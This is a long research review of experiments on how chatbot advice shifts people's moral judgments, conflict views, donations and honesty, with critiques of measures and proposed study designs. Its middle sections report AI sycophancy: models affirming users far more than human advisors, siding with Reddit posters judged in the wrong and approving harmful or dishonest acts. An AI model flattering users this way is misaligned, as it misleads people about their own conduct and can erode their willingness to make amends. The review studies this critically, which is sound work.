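But the last wave of Study 1 used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot. A participant who read about the crying baby again could remember deciding that smothering it was wrong, and give the same answer to be consistent. The dilemma about killing the young Hitler is also hard to forget. Such memories could keep the scores apart for weeks even if people would judge a new case no differently than before.

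Memory explains the duty group's scores more easily than the consequence group's. The duty chatbot took the same position in every dilemma, so people only had to remember that it was against causing harm. The consequence chatbot's verdict depended on the version. If people had remembered only that it approved of smothering the baby, they would have accepted the harm in both versions, which would have lowered D without raising U. But after two weeks, U was still well above its starting level and D was no lower than at the start. So people must have remembered which verdict went with which version, or kept some habit of comparing outcomes. The habit seems more likely, because the 20 dilemmas come in near-identical pairs, and it would be a modest sign of a real change in how people judge such cases.

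Held-out dilemmas in the final wave could have shown whether that habit carried over. The policy proposals came closest to such a test, but participants rated them only once, in the same session as the conversations.

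## Chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts

Lyu and colleagues' duty chatbot argued the same way with everyone assigned to it. An ordinary chatbot has no assigned theory, and its advice depends partly on who is asking. Suppose Ruth wants to keep her mother at home and her brother wants the care home. The chatbot may side with whichever of them describes the quarrel to it. This tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or has done is called sycophancy.

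Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and tested how it affects people. They first gave 11 models three sets of messages. The first set contained general requests for advice, and the models approved of what the user had done or planned 48 percentage points more often than human advisors, who approved 39% of the time. The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One poster, described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, had left rubbish in a park. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set described harmful or dishonest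 acts, and the models approved of 47% of them.

The article reports that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. In the Reddit set, the human approval rate is zero only because the researchers picked posts that readers had condemned. The other two rates leave out replies with no explicit verdict, which were the majority. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice were counted. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the rest, so models probably do approve more often than people, but the size of the gap depends on how replies are counted.

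### Imagined quarrels and real ones

In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. Readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had defended them. Participants read either GPT-4o's defence or a reply in the same style that took the readers' view. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how right their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. A second experiment, with 801 people, used the same stories but told some participants that the reply came from a person.

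In the live experiment, participants discussed their own conflicts instead of other people's stories. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in a preprint with the same title. They recruited 800 people who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four common kinds, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

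The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the affirming chatbot than with the disapproving one, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Difference in points | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| I should make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
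| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Would use this advisor again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was the participant's own, perhaps because people had already thought about it and knew more about it than the chatbot did. If the two groups in the live experiment were about equal in size, the intervals imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 for participants' belief that they were in the right and 0.3 for their intention to make amends. So the chatbot's stance had a clearer effect on how people judged themselves than on what they meant to do.

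People who thought the reply came from a human rated it more highly than people who thought it came from AI. The label had no detectable effect on how much the reply influenced them, much as Krügel and colleagues had found with trolley dilemmas.

People also don't always act on their intentions. The closest thing to an action in these experiments was writing a message to the other person. Of the people who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read the affirming one. But the conflict was imagined, and nobody sent the messages. In real life, apologising can hurt a person's pride, and the other person may reject the apology.

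### A push that the average hides

In the live experiment, participants brought their own moral questions, and the researchers had the chatbot affirm or condemn whatever the participant had done. Most of the earlier experiments set the chatbot's direction without regard to the user's opinion, so its influence could show up in an average. A sycophantic advisor pushes users with different opinions in different directions, so these effects can cancel out completely in an average.

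Chatbots that take the user's side can push people further apart without changing the average opinion. In a hypothetical study, 100 pairs of siblings rate whether an elderly parent should stay at home or move into care, on a scale from 1 (certainly stay at home) to 9 (certainly move into care). In each pair, one sibling starts at 3 and the other at 7. Each talks to a chatbot that agrees with them, and the ratings move to 2 and 8. The average is still 5, so a researcher who compared average support for care homes before and after would report no influence, although everyone had moved and the two sides were now six points apart instead of four.

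To detect this, a researcher can score each person's change relative to where that person started:

outward change = (rating after − rating before) × direction

The direction is +1 for people who started above the midpoint and −1 for people who started below it. Ruth's change is (2 − 3) × −1 = 1, and her brother's is (8 − 7) × 1 = 1, so the average outward change is one point. People who started at the midpoint have no direction, so the researcher has to ask which way they lean.

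The standard deviation also rises in this example, from 2 to 3, but it can rise without either side becoming more extreme on average. This would happen if the chatbot merely unsettled people, so that half of each group moved up a point and half moved down.

| | Before | Everyone affirmed | Everyone drawn inwards | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 7 | 2, 8 | 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
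| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Gap between the two sides | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average outward change | – | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Measuring outward change can still miss some of the influence, because affirmation may make a person surer of their verdict without changing it. Ruth might stay at 3 but go from 60% to 90% certain, which matters if she then stops looking for reasons against her view. Someone who starts at 9 can't move outwards on the scale at all, so asking about certainty may be the only way to detect the effect. Like the rating, certainty needs a baseline measurement.

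Measuring outward change also requires a control group. Regression to the mean made the Hong Kong chatbot's influence look larger than it was, but here it would make the influence look smaller, because it moves people toward the middle while the chatbot pushes them outward. If people who got no advice drifted from 3 and 7 to 3.5 and 6.5, an advised group that stayed at 3 and 7 would seem unaffected, even though the chatbot had kept each of them half a point further from the middle.

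Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem of the unchanged average by asking people how right they themselves had been. If Ruth and her brother both talk to an affirming chatbot, both ratings go up, because each of them is rating their own conduct. But participants answered only after the chat, so the study can't show how far anyone's view moved, or whether people who were already sure of themselves moved more than people who had doubts.

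### How harsh are Reddit's users?

The comparison between models and people has drawn more criticism than the experiments have. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human data came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. If so, chatbots might look sycophantic only because the people they were compared with were unusually harsh.

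For evidence about Reddit, Maier and colleagues cite *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which analyses seven datasets of people's choices between pairs of replies to find out which features they favour. It does not examine Cheng and colleagues' work. Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance and emphasised bad consequences, while the people who rated another dataset disliked such replies. This partly supports the objection, but Reddit users also favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance, so they were not simply looking for criticism.

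Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, also raised questions about the study's methods. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisors, editors and neutral outsiders. They say their results held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often expect a chatbot to be similarly neutral. They say it is an open question whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do.

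Maier and colleagues, who raised the objection, also provide the best answer to it. In their own experiment, which didn't rely on Reddit, human and AI advisors discussed the same donation decision, and 87% of the AI advisors affirmed the user's actions, compared with 47% of the human ones. That 40-point gap is not far from the 48-point gap that Cheng and colleagues found for general advice, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the topics and counting rules differ.

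The dispute also has little bearing on the results of the live experiment, because the researchers compared two chatbots with each other. Reddit's harshness affects how unusual a chatbot's agreement looks, but not whether that agreement influences the user.

### Hearing one side

When Ruth tells a chatbot about losing her temper with her brother, she knows why she did it, and she may leave out what she said to him first. A chatbot that believes her account could reasonably conclude that she was in the right, so its approval may be a response to the story she told.

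This doesn't explain the Reddit results, because the forum's readers also heard only one side and still judged the posters to be in the wrong. It is a stronger objection to the claim that the affirming chatbot distorted people's judgment in the live experiment. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and had no independent verdict on who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot would have misled them. The experiment shows that people's view of their own conduct depends on what the chatbot says about it, but not which group judged themselves more accurately.

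*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test that presents a model with the same conflict from each party's side in turn. If the model supports both, its judgments are inconsistent, and showing this doesn't require an outside verdict on who was right. But the two accounts have to contain the same facts. If Ruth and her brother each describe their argument and leave out their own worst behaviour, a model could consistently side with both, because it is judging two different stories.

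### Which chatbot moved people?

Cheng and colleagues had no group without advice and no neutral chatbot. Their published percentages imply that people in the live experiment rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after the affirming chatbot and about 4.2 after the disapproving one. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of this difference came from the affirming chatbot raising people's ratings and how much from the disapproving one lowering them. The disapproving chatbot could account for all of it, since people often think they were in the right before they consult anyone.

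The researchers say they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. That problem is real, but they could have avoided it by including a group that rated its conflicts without any advice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflict scenarios in a single conversation. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to a neutral one, and were no less willing to take that person's perspective. This suggests that the disapproving chatbot may have caused much of the gap in the live experiment. The evidence is inconclusive, because blaming the other person is not the same as feeling in the right, and the neutral replies may have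 seemed like approval here too.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the clearest test of whether it matters to include a comparison group that gets no advice. Each of its 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and shares. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either had no chat, chatted with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The chatbots used GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

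The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. For the more affirming version, the share was 77%. The table shows how final decisions changed, in standard deviations, compared with decisions made without a chat. "Up" means the higher of the two options, such as sending more money.

| | People leaning up | People leaning down | Gap between them |
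|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More affirming chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides. If equal numbers leaned each way, it changed the average decision by less than 0.01 standard deviations, so comparing only the averages would have missed this effect. These real data show the same pattern as the third column of the earlier invented table, where everyone moves toward the middle.

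The gap between the two sides was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more affirming chatbot than with the ordinary one (p < 0.001). This difference arose because the ordinary chatbot drew people together, while the more affirming one left them about where they would have been without a chat. Without the no-chat comparison in the first row, the difference would have looked like evidence that affirmation drives people apart. Cheng and colleagues' results could have a similar explanation.

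The sycophantic chatbot brought the two sides closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the rest of the reply. In tasks with a correct answer, people became more accurate after the ordinary chat, by 0.12 standard deviations, and the two sides moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts. At least some of the movement was therefore probably people correcting their mistakes.

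That explanation may not apply to quarrels. A chatbot can tell someone facts about shares that they didn't know, but when Ruth describes a row with her brother, nearly all the facts come from her. She is most likely to lack his point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no sign that the effects differed for moral decisions, but their moral tasks involved small sums and public policies. They accept that affirmation might have stronger effects where someone's identity is at stake.

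Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All 102 raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no trend in this imbalance since 2024.

### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation with a chatbot may matter less than regular use. In their largest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Every other day for three weeks, people in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters such as relationships and careers with their chatbot.

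Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group's certainty in its views stayed level or fell slightly, whereas it should have risen steadily if the effects of affirmation build up. The group was more certain than people who talked to the challenging chatbot, but not reliably more certain than those who talked to the neutral one, and it scored no lower than the neutral group on intellectual humility (d = 0.01). These were averages across many topics, so the effects could have been stronger in the few conversations about a serious quarrel.

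Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). It also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family, rather than the chatbot, for personal advice (d = 0.19). Its members did not spend less time with others.

In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26). An advisor could therefore affect a moral choice without changing the person's opinion. For example, if Ruth feels understood and doesn't ring her brother, her rating stays at 3, but she never hears the argument that might have changed it.

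## What people do after AI advice, with real money and weeks later

Most experiments on AI moral advice have recorded only what people say, not what they do, such as whether Ruth rings her brother. One remedy is an incentivised choice, which has real consequences, so that a generous answer costs money. Another is to contact people weeks later and ask how they acted. The two methods have so far given different impressions. AI advice made no clear difference to how much money people gave away, but three-quarters of the people advised in a large British trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

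### A £97 prize to share

Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to divide the money as the winner had decided. Some people decided alone, while others first discussed the decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant who acted as an advisor. Neither kind of advisor had instructions to favour giving or keeping the money. The final sample was 572 people, of whom about 149 were advisors and roughly 423 made a donation decision.

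| | AI advice | Human advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | £21.9 to £29.7 | £24.5 to £32.2 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.11 for AI advice versus no advice). Yet participants rated the AI as much more rational (d = 0.98) and trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisors, and its advice as much more convincing (d = 0.91).

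The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It was also more agreeable. It affirmed users in 87% of chats and never openly challenged them, while human advisors challenged them in 3% of chats. Participants who thought their advisor agreed with them tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was human or AI (correlations of about −0.4).

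The comparison with human advisors is a little weak because only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had, even though the researchers had told them so. The donation result was the same among those who did believe it. The source of advice may matter more in other settings. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Babin and Chauhan in which people behaved more prosocially in economic games after human advice than after AI advice.

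### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

People in the AI group gave £4.6 less than people who got no advice. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −£10 to +£1, so the results are consistent with AI advice cutting donations by a third or raising them very slightly. The test found no statistically significant difference, but this does not show that the advice had no effect.

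Maier and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as they were if it had one. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 70% confident that there was no effect (2.4 ÷ 3.4). The evidence of no difference was somewhat stronger between AI and human advice (a factor of 5.2) and between human advice and none (5.9).

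However, a Bayes factor depends on what "an effect" means. The researchers used a standard setting, which assumes that an effect is equally likely to be larger or smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Donations had a standard deviation of about £24, so this setting gives a 50% chance to a gap of more than £17 in either direction. The data are strong evidence against gaps that large, which makes "no effect" look good by comparison. But if AI advice lowered donations by £5, the observed gap would be about 3.5 times as likely as it would be with no effect. The £5 figure was chosen after seeing the result, so this comparison shouldn't count as evidence of an effect, but it shows that the data hardly distinguish no effect from a modest one.

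Before chatting, people in the two advice groups said how much they were thinking of giving. This figure accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave, and adjusting for it shrinks the margin of error on the difference between AI and human advice from about £5.50 to about £3. The people who got no advice never stated a first preference, so the researchers couldn't make the same adjustment when comparing advice with no advice, which is the comparison that matters most.

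Because the control group wasn't asked for a first figure, the groups also differed in something other than the advice. Someone who has typed "£50" may feel committed to it or may reconsider it. The £4.6 gap combines any such effect with the effect of the conversation. Asking the control group for a first figure, and then for a final one a few minutes later, would have solved both problems.

Averages can also hide influence on individuals. Two people in the AI group cut their donations by £96 and £73 after the chat, which alone lowered the group's average by about £1.20. In the human group, one person gave £97 less than planned and another gave £72 more. Nobody knows whether the advice caused these changes. Smaller changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested an ordinary chatbot on decisions about money and other matters, it moved people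 on each side only about 0.1 standard deviations towards the other. In the donation experiment, that would be about £2.50 in each direction.

### A model that gives everything away when nobody is there

Maier and colleagues also put the donation decision to the model without a user. It gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 queries, whether they prompted it as a participant or as an advisor. In the live chats it named an amount 64% of the time, averaging £36.7. Human advisors named an amount half as often, but their average was almost the same (£35.9).

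The researchers think the model's suggestions came to resemble people's because it accommodated the user's point of view. Another possibility is that a model can give away all £97 because it has no use for the money, whereas recommending that to someone with rent to pay would be poor advice. But the model still gave everything away when prompted as an advisor, which makes this less likely. An easy test of the researchers' explanation would be to script the user's side of the conversation, naming £10 in some chats and £90 in others, and see whether the model's suggestions follow.

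Whatever the cause, judging by the 20 queries of the model alone, one would have expected AI advice to raise donations sharply, yet people who got the advice gave no more than people who didn't. The model's suggestions in conversation were much less generous than its own answers. They were still higher, on average, than what people gave without advice, but users gave much less than the model suggested.

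Many studies measure only a model's own answers. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, the prompt tells a model to divide $100 between itself and another player and to reply with a single whole number. Other versions of the prompt call the model "generous" or "selfish". This test can compare models or prompts under identical conditions, but it doesn't show what a model would tell a user who has already said that $20 seems about right. Similarly, o1-mini almost always recommended pulling the lever in the trolley problem, but a user who said they could never touch the lever might get a different answer.

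### Three-quarters say they followed the advice

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since 75.6% of the people who got advice later said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies. The researchers call this a 27% increase, which is correct in relative terms (75.6 ÷ 59.5 = 1.27), but the absolute difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22).

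GPT-4o gives advice whatever the topic. Even in the hobby conversations it made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and a suggestion like trying a new board game is easy to follow. Some people may also say they followed the advice because they think the researchers hope they did, or because they remember their behaviour as more decisive than it was. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

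Even the 16 points do not measure how much the advice changed what people did. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people to ring a relative they have fallen out with, and 75 do. The advice produced 15 calls if 60 people would have rung anyway, but only one if 74 would have. To find out how many would have rung anyway, researchers would have to ask a group that never got this advice whether they had rung the relative. The hobby group can't supply that number, because its members reported whether they had followed suggestions about something else. It would be better to ask everyone about the action itself, without mentioning advice, for example "Have you rung your brother since we last spoke?"

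This problem is worse when the AI agrees with what people already plan to do. If Ruth tells a chatbot that she plans to ring her brother on Sunday, and it replies that this sounds like a good idea, she can truthfully say three weeks later that she followed its advice. In the donation experiment, where the AI affirmed nearly everyone, most people who stuck to their original figure could have said the same. High compliance can therefore occur without any change in behaviour. Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between a chatbot's overall sycophancy and how often people followed its advice, although in exploratory analyses people followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them or sought their approval.

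The researchers also compared people by how serious their problem was. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, barely more than the 59.5% in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't rely on chatbots less when more is at stake. But the researchers could not assign severity at random, and they had no comparison group of people with equally severe problems who received no advice. So it is unclear how much the chatbot influenced the people with the most severe problems.

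### Whether following the advice did people good

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Talking for 20 minutes about something they enjoy seems to have given the hobby group a temporary lift, so the early gap doesn't necessarily mean that the advice upset anyone.

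People who said they had followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who said they had not. This doesn't show that the advice made them happier, because the pattern was at least as strong in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better, or people who like to give positive answers give them to every question. The randomised comparison avoids this problem, and it showed no lasting benefit.

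### When the chatbot knows the user

In half of the advice conversations, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. This personalisation raised reported compliance from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be negligible. At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had this information had slightly higher well-being than those whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the hobby group.

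*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, at first seems to contradict this. It analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships daily for five days. One group's chatbot had their answers to a long survey, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had no information about them. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

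On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than people with the unpersonalised one, by 0.39 points in the survey group and 0.34 in the memory group. Willingness then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group, whose gap had roughly halved by the fifth day. The researchers suggest that people may be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them before they are familiar with it. That can't explain the memory group's lower willingness on the first day, because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. Akbulut and colleagues note that both personalised chatbots, unlike the third, had instructions on how to tailor their replies. Those instructions may have made the advice less appealing even when the chatbot had no personal information to use.

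The British study asked people weeks later whether they had followed the advice, while Akbulut and colleagues asked about intentions on the same day. All 992 of their participants talked to a chatbot, so the rise over the week could come from growing trust, from the different topics set each day or from answering the same question five times. A group that answered the daily questions without a chatbot would have helped separate these explanations.

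Akbulut and colleagues could compare what people said with what they did on one measure, self-disclosure. The groups reported disclosing similar amounts about themselves, but the number of disclosures in the transcripts rose faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation. This finding was exploratory, but it is a reason to count actions where possible instead of relying on people's descriptions of them.

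The study ended with a small test of reliance on AI. Participants listed uses for a paperclip, believing that each workable idea would earn them money. They could look at suggestions from an AI assistant, some of which were physically impossible. Five days with a personalised chatbot did not make people accept more of the impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had remembered them may have accepted more of the plausible ones (p = 0.03, in another exploratory analysis), but accepting a plausible suggestion is not necessarily a mistake.

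### Paid to lie

AI advice did change behaviour in an earlier experiment with real money, reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023). Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each reported point was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of participants. Nobody could check an individual's roll, but honest reports average 3.5 across a large group, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

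Before reporting, most participants read short advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-J, an open model much weaker than today's chatbots, wrote the rest after the researchers trained it on human examples. The table shows average reports from participants who were not told whether a person or an AI wrote their advice, and from a group that read no advice.

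| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to be dishonest | 4.59 | 4.58 |
| Advice to be honest | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| No advice | 3.98 | 3.98 |

After AI advice to be dishonest, the average report rose by 0.61 points (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.89). The share of people reporting a 6 rose from 21% to 32%, compared with the roughly 17% expected from honest reporting. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference; their average report was 4.61. Other participants guessed the source of their text correctly 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

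Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. It could have reduced lying, since people who read no advice over-reported by almost half a point. Leib and colleagues suggest that people who are tempted to lie look for a justification, and that advice can supply one. That would explain the result, since advice to be honest doesn't justify lying.

Participants' answers afterwards fit this account. Those who had read dishonest advice from a known source rated over-reporting as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice did (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale). They also rated it as more acceptable and more common. But they answered after reporting their roll, so some may have lied first and found reasons later, as Leib and colleagues point out. And believing that more people cheat doesn't necessarily mean caring less about honesty. A second temptation, with no advice about it, would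 have been a better test of whether their values had shifted.

### Why the die moved and the donations did not

Both experiments with money measured choices between personal gain and a moral consideration, so we can put the results on one scale. A positive number means that people who got advice kept or claimed more for themselves than people who got none. We calculated the figures in standard deviations from the published averages and intervals.

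| | Donation after an AI chat | Die roll after AI advice to lie | Die roll after AI advice to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the advice | None set | Towards own gain | Against own gain |
| Shift towards own gain | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.61 | −0.17 to 0.20 |

Chance and imprecise measurement could account for much of the difference between the experiment that found a change in behaviour and the one that did not. The interval for donations just includes 0.42, the best estimate for advice to lie.

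If the difference is real, the size of the stakes probably doesn't explain it. Reporting a 1 as a 6 earned £2.50 with a one in ten chance of being paid, so the lie was worth 25p on average. If the donation lottery had a single winner, keeping the full £97 was worth about 23p on average. People may respond more to the size of a prize than to its odds, and £97 is a much larger prize than £2.50. Nobody has tested this by varying the stakes while keeping the advice the same.

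The die-roll reports determined how much people earned, so AI advice affects choices about money as well as what people say. The British trial leaves more doubt because its outcome was neither paid nor observed. In the Danish statin trial, far fewer patients collected a prescription than the researchers had forecast, which is a reason not to assume that reported and observed behaviour will match.

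An explicit push is a better explanation. Leib and colleagues used only texts that two independent readers agreed were clear and encouraged the intended behaviour. ChatGPT-5.5 was not assigned a behaviour to encourage, and it mostly endorsed whatever the user proposed. We should not expect advice with no consistent direction to shift the average choice, even if each conversation is persuasive. But the advice to be honest was just as explicit and had no detectable effect, so a push may also need to favour something people already want to do, such as keeping the money.

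That possibility matters for agreeable chatbots, which Maier and colleagues expected might help people rationalise keeping more for themselves. The £4.6 gap is in that direction, but it could be due to chance. They could test the idea by repeating the experiment with three chatbots: one arguing for giving more, one for keeping more, and one with no instructions. The first two should move donations in opposite directions if any explicit push is enough, but only the second should have much effect if people mainly want permission to keep the money.

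## Which measures and designs could detect a value shift

An experiment with chatbots that argue for either donating money or keeping it would show whether their advice changes donations, but not why. People might give more because they learned how little a mosquito net costs, because they came to care more about strangers, or because they just entered the amount the chatbot named.

Every measure that researchers have used so far can change while values stay the same.

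| Measure | Change it detects | What it misses | What can imitate a value shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgment | A different answer to one case | Why the answer changed, and whether other answers would | New facts, wording, copying the advice |
| Value ratings | A change in how much people say a consequence matters | Weights that people can't report | Reading the scale differently |
| Intercept and slope | A push on everyone (intercept), or a change in how closely choices follow ratings (slope) | Whether the ratings themselves have changed | An exaggerated idea of a benefit |
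| Value concordance | Choices that no longer fit stated values | Advice that moves values and choices together | New facts that give people good reason to depart from an earlier attitude |
| Process dissociation scores | Separate changes in rejecting harm and in maximising good outcomes | Whether people object to harm or to acting at all | Copying or remembering verdicts |
| Certainty and spread | People growing surer or moving apart while the average stays the same | A push that moves everyone equally | Random movement, which also increases spread |
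| Incentivised choice | A change that survives when money is at stake | The reason for the change | An excuse to do what people already wanted |
| Debrief-and-revise test | Whether people keep a choice after learning what influenced it | Influence that people don't mind | Reluctance to go back on an answer |

The measures have different weaknesses, so they are more useful together. People can't copy a chatbot's verdict on a case it never discussed. If they have started to read a rating scale differently, their ratings will change, but they may still choose the same option. The best single test is therefore a set of choices in held-out dilemmas, with all relevant facts stated. The debrief-and-revise test is the weakest evidence of a value shift, because people without settled values may also leave their answers unchanged.

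### A shift that had gone by the next task

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) combined several of these features. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time. Participants wrote advice for the person facing each dilemma and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Only the second dilemma involved AI: 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text that restated its considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

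The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and participants rate how similar they are to each person from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues compared ratings for personal aims, such as success and independence, with ratings for social ones, such as security and helping others. After the conversations, people's priorities had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal aims than those of people who read the fixed text (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Minutes later, after the third dilemma, the difference was close to zero.

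Responses to the third dilemma suggest that the conversation brought some considerations to mind for a while, but didn't change how much weight people give them in new cases. If the researchers had stopped after the conversation, they could have reported that chatbots change people's values. The temporary effect still matters to someone who makes a decision straight afterwards. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

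Rahman and colleagues also avoided asking the same questions repeatedly. They split the questionnaire's 57 descriptions into three sets of 19 and tested the sets on 100 other people. People ranked similarly on each set, but some average scores differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect of the chatbots. The researchers could separate the chatbots' effect from the differences between sets only because they varied the order of the sets and adjusted for those differences.

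### Five groups and one decision

A trial built around Ruth's decision could test for a lasting change. All participants read about her mother's dementia, two falls and wish to die at home. A random half immediately say what Ruth should do and how certain they are, and everyone answers the same questions later in the session. Participants are also randomly assigned to different ways of spending the ten minutes after reading the case.

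| Group | What people do |
|---|---|
| No advice | Write down their own thoughts about the case |
| Decision aid | Read a fixed page about both options, with no recommendation |
| Ordinary chatbot | Discuss the case with a chatbot that has no instruction to favour either side |
| Safety chatbot | Discuss it with a chatbot told to argue that safety should count for more |
| Wishes chatbot | Discuss it with a chatbot told to argue that the mother's wishes should count for more |

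The two chatbots with a lean keep that lean whatever the user's initial view, so some people who want Ruth's mother to move will get a chatbot that agrees with them, and others will get one that doesn't. This avoids the problem in the Hong Kong study, where the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway. Comparing the users of these two chatbots gives the clearest test of influence, because the chatbots push in opposite directions. Comparing each group with the no-advice group, which also gets ten minutes to reflect, shows which chatbot moved people. Comparing the decision aid with the ordinary chatbot shows what a conversation adds to a page of facts.

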